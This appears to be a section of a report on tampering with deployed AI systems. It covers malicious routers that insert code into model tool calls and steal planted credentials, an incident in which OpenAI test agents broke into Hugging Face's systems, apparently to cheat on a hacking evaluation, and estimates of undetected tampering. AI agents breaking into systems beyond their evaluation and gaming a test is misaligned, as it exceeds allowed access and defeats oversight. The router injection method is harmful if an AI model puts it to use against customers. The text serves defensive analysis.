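In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) searched for tampering by routers, the companies that forward customers' requests to models. They bought access to 28 paid routers through online shops and collected 400 free ones from public communities. One paid router and eight free ones inserted malicious code into what they returned.

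Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* reports that the routers put this code into tool calls, the messages a model uses to request actions from other software, such as running a command. If a customer's software executes tool calls automatically, it could run the attacker's code without anyone reading it. In the same study, 17 routers accessed cloud credentials that the researchers had planted as bait, and one took cryptocurrency from a researcher's wallet.

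Signed responses would expose code that a router had added. But Crosley (2026) reports in *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, a blog post based on the full paper, that the researchers found no major provider signing its tool calls. None of the four agent programs they tested checked whether a response had changed in transit.

Nine out of 428 is about 2%, but this rate is not an estimate for all routers. The researchers took their sample from online marketplaces and public communities, so the rate may be too high for an established company with large customers. For the routers in the study, it is probably a minimum, because two of them used triggers to evade detection, and the researchers would have missed any router whose trigger they never set off.

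### A break-in with no known changes to models

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a site where people download open-weight models, and stayed for about two and a half days. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's view that the agents were trying to cheat on the test.

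Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or hosted applications, and says the company verified that its published software packages and container images (ready-to-run bundles of software) were clean. The second statement is stronger because it reports the result of a check, while the first depends on how much evidence investigators had and where they looked.

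In the Hugging Face incident, the agents had gained permission to write to some systems. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face later found no unauthorised software change that had reached users, and no database changes from the machines investigators examined. Dubach warns that these findings are limited and do not mean the agents lacked write access. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* says, without that qualification, that nobody tampered with any public models.

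A hospital that had recorded its triage model's hash before July could download the model again and compare hashes to determine whether its own file had been altered, without relying on the investigation.

Hugging Face's own monitoring, which uses language models to sort security alerts, detected the break-in through a combination of signals. The company then closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced stolen credentials. This is encouraging, but the agents left a log of more than 17,000 events, and an intruder who wanted to replace one model file would probably need far fewer.

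### What the known cases leave out

We know about these cases because somebody detected a problem and made it public. Suppose attackers alter *N* live systems, the chance that anyone detects a given change is *d*, and the chance that whoever detects it tells the public is *p*. The expected number of known cases is

N × d × p

The number of known cases does not show how many alterations occurred. Four known cases could be the only four alterations, or they could be what became public out of 400, if each alteration had a 10% chance of being detected and each detected one had a 10% chance of being disclosed.

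The known cases also overrepresent crude tampering, because it is easier to detect. Suppose attackers make 100 crude changes and 100 subtle ones, and defenders detect 90% of the crude changes but only 5% of the subtle ones. Even if defenders disclose everything they find, the public will know of 90 crude changes and 5 subtle ones. Subtle tampering will seem rare even though it makes up half of the total. Figures for how long tampering lasted before it was found are misleading for a similar reason, because they leave out changes that nobody has found.

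Publicly disclosed cases can overstate the role of users in detecting tampering. A company has little reason to announce a bad prompt that an internal check catches after five minutes, but it has to say something if thousands of users have already seen the result. xAI's automated checks may have stopped other changes that the public never heard about, so the two Grok cases do not show how often those checks fail.

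A company could measure how often detection fails by planting harmless changes in its own service without telling the staff who are supposed to find them. If the staff find 12 out of 40, the detection probability is about 30% for changes of that kind, though a real attacker might make a different kind of change.

A company could also estimate how many real changes it has missed by comparing two detection methods. Suppose user reports reveal 20 changes over several years and hash checks reveal 10, with 4 changes found by both. The hash checks then found 4 of the 20 changes that users reported, or 20%. If the two methods are independent, the 10 changes that the hash checks found are also about 20% of all changes, so the total is about 50. The company knows of 26, so it has missed about 24. The true number is probably higher, because obvious changes are easier for both methods to find, and the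 estimate leaves out changes that neither method can detect.

The table compares the known cases, including Anthropic's faults and the Hugging Face break-in, where nobody is known to have tampered with a model.

| Case | What changed | Who could change it | How long it lasted | Who noticed first | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, February 2025 | The prompt told Grok to ignore certain sources | An xAI employee | Briefly | Users | xAI reversed the change |
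| Grok, May 2025 | The prompt dictated a response on a political topic | Someone who bypassed xAI's review | Several hours | Users | xAI published its prompts and promised stricter review and constant monitoring |
| Claude, August to September 2025 | Routing and the choice of tokens, by accident | Anthropic's engineers | 8 to 30 days before the first fix for each fault | Users | Anthropic fixed the faults and promised better evaluations of live systems |
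| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Two versions of a software package | Attackers with stolen publishing credentials | About two and a half hours | A user whose computer crashed | PyPI blocked the package; LiteLLM rebuilt its release process |
| Nine routers, study published April 2026 | Tool calls on their way to customers | Whoever controlled the router | Unknown | Researchers who were looking for it | The researchers tested defences that customers can use |
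| Hugging Face, July 2026 | No known change to public models | AI agents with stolen credentials | About two and a half days of access | Hugging Face's monitoring | Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt machines and replaced credentials |
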